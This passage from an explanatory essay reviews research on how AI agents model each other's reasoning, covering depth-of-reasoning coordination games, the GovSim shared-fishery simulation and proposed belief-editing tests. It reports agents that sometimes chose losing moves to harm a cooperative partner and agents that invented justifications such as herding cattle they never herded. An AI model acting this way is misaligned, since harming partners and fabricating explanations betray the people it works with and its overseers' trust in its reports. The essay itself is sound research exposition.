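| 2 and 2 | both switch | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | both switch | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | one switches, one stays | 75 |
| 1 and 2 | one switches, one stays | 75 |

Two agents that model each other to the same depth do no better than two that have no model of each other, while a pair with depths 1 and 2 earns the maximum score. The pattern was similar in tasks where agents had to get past each other in a small grid or cook together. In one grid, pairs whose depths differed by one took seven or eight moves, while the other pairs almost never finished within the limit of 30.

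Mu and colleagues conclude that agents should work out how deeply their partner reasons. They built an adaptive agent that keeps a prediction for each depth and tracks which has been most accurate. With partners of fixed depth, it scored at least 70 of 75 points. But two adaptive agents that always used the most accurate prediction scored 0 with each other, because they kept adjusting in the same way. A version that chose among the predictions at random, favouring the accurate ones, averaged 68 with a copy of itself.

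This success may come more from the randomness than from the model. Two agents with no model of each other could toss a coin after every failure and repeat their choice after every success. They would fail in the first round with probability ½, in both of the first two rounds with probability ¼, and so on. On average, they would fail about once per game and earn about 70 points.

The effect of depth was also much weaker when agents had three options instead of two. Two agents of depth 1 then averaged 54 points, while pairs of depths 1 and 2 averaged 47 or 61, depending on which agent had which role. Choosing at random every round would earn 50. Mu and colleagues also made the agents' choices more random in this test, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the extra option. In the cooking task, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did almost as well as the adaptive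 agent across a range of partners, averaging 49 steps to the adaptive agent's 48.

### "What if everybody did this?"

The experiments above concern models of particular partners. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced a simulation called GovSim and used it to study reasoning about a whole group. Five agents, who can talk to each other, share a resource such as a fishery and decide each month how much to take. If they take too much for too long, the resource collapses.

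Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. If the five agents each take 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills. If they each take 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tonnes and the third with 40, and the agents then empty it. An agent that considers only its own catch can easily miss the danger, because its two extra tonnes lower the next month's stock by only 4 tonnes, while two extra tonnes from every agent lower it by 20.

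Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested let the shared resource collapse, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication was important to success. Survival also improved when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt gave a specific amount and told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than that.

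Among these experiments, this prompt comes closest to giving agents an explicit causal model of their society. It describes what would happen to a shared resource if the whole group adopted a policy, but it does not predict what the other agents will do. The researchers also worked out the sustainable amount, so the agents did not have to.

The improvement therefore has several possible explanations. The agents may have needed only the number, in which case "take no more than 10 tonnes" would have helped just as much. The number may also have given the group something to agree on, as the lamp did for the robots in the corridor. Or the phrase about everyone may have worked as a moral appeal. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some groups the number without mentioning other agents, and asking other groups "what if everybody did this?" but leaving them to work out the number.

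The survival figure also comes from 2024 models, so it is not a guide to what current models can do. The same caution applies to the other language-model experiments described here, which all used models from 2025 or earlier. Researchers were still using GovSim in September 2026, when *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examined self-governance in one of its simulated commons.

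### Describing a partner and acting on the description

Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. In the corridor, a language-model agent might correctly report that B goes in one meeting out of five. Going would then earn it an average of 3 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points, while waiting would earn 0.2. If it waits anyway, it has literal but not functional theory of mind, and loses an average of one point per meeting.

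Most tests of theory of mind in language models cover only the literal kind. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) finds that the models match adults on some standard tests but fail on harder ones and on slightly altered versions of easy ones. Nguyen notes that most of these tests consist of answering questions. A high score on them does not show that a model would coordinate well.

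The experiments above show signs of the gap. Flint Ashery and colleagues quizzed their models about the rules, the payoffs and the record of play, and the models nearly always scored above 80 per cent and often close to 100. Yet agents sometimes chose a letter that they expected to lose them points, to harm a partner who shared their interests. Hypothetical Minds' long walks in the prisoner's dilemma are another example, although its weakness there was in navigation rather than in dealing with its partner.

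### Does the stated model drive the choice?

When an agent's description of its partner matches its action, the description may have led to the action, the agent may have produced both separately from the same record, or it may have made up the description afterwards. Flint Ashery and colleagues had their agents choose a letter before giving a reason, so that the reason could not influence the choice. Riedl's agents sometimes justified their numbers by citing their personas' life experience. One mentioned herding cattle, although it had never done so.

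Mu and colleagues' design comes closer to an answer. Their agent first predicts its partner's move, and the program then adds that prediction to the text the agent uses to choose its own move. Agents of depths 1 and 2 use the same language model and see the same record, but receive different predictions. With a partner of depth 0, one earned 75 points and the other 0. The stated prediction clearly affected the choice in this system, but the researchers built the agent to work this way, and an agent that reasons freely may not.

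A more general test would edit the belief directly. Suppose robot A is a language-model agent that writes down the chance that B will go and then makes its choice. Researchers pause it after it writes the number, change only that number, and let it continue. With the corridor's payoffs, A should go if the chance is below 30 per cent and wait if it is above. The researchers can try many numbers to see whether A's choice changes, and whether it does so near 30 per cent. Richens and Everitt's proofs also use the point at which an agent changes its choice, but to recover a model that the agent has not stated.

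If A goes equally often whatever the number is, the number doesn't affect its choice. A might still have a model of B, because it could ignore the edited sentence and rely on the record of B's past moves. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with records that fit both the original number and the new one. They should also rephrase the belief without changing its meaning, to check that A reacts to the content and not to any change in the text.

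In *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, Jain and Khurana (2026) propose a similar experiment for teams of people and AI systems, but report no results. Researchers would disturb the team's shared model and measure the effect on trust and performance. Researchers whose work Nguyen surveys have already edited the internal activity that represents other people's beliefs in language models, and these edits changed the models' answers to questions about those beliefs. Making the same edits in an agent that has to act with a partner would show whether they also change its choices.

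Observing agents at work cannot replace such tests. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR described many agents coordinating through shared messages, but this description alone does not show what models of each other the agents held.
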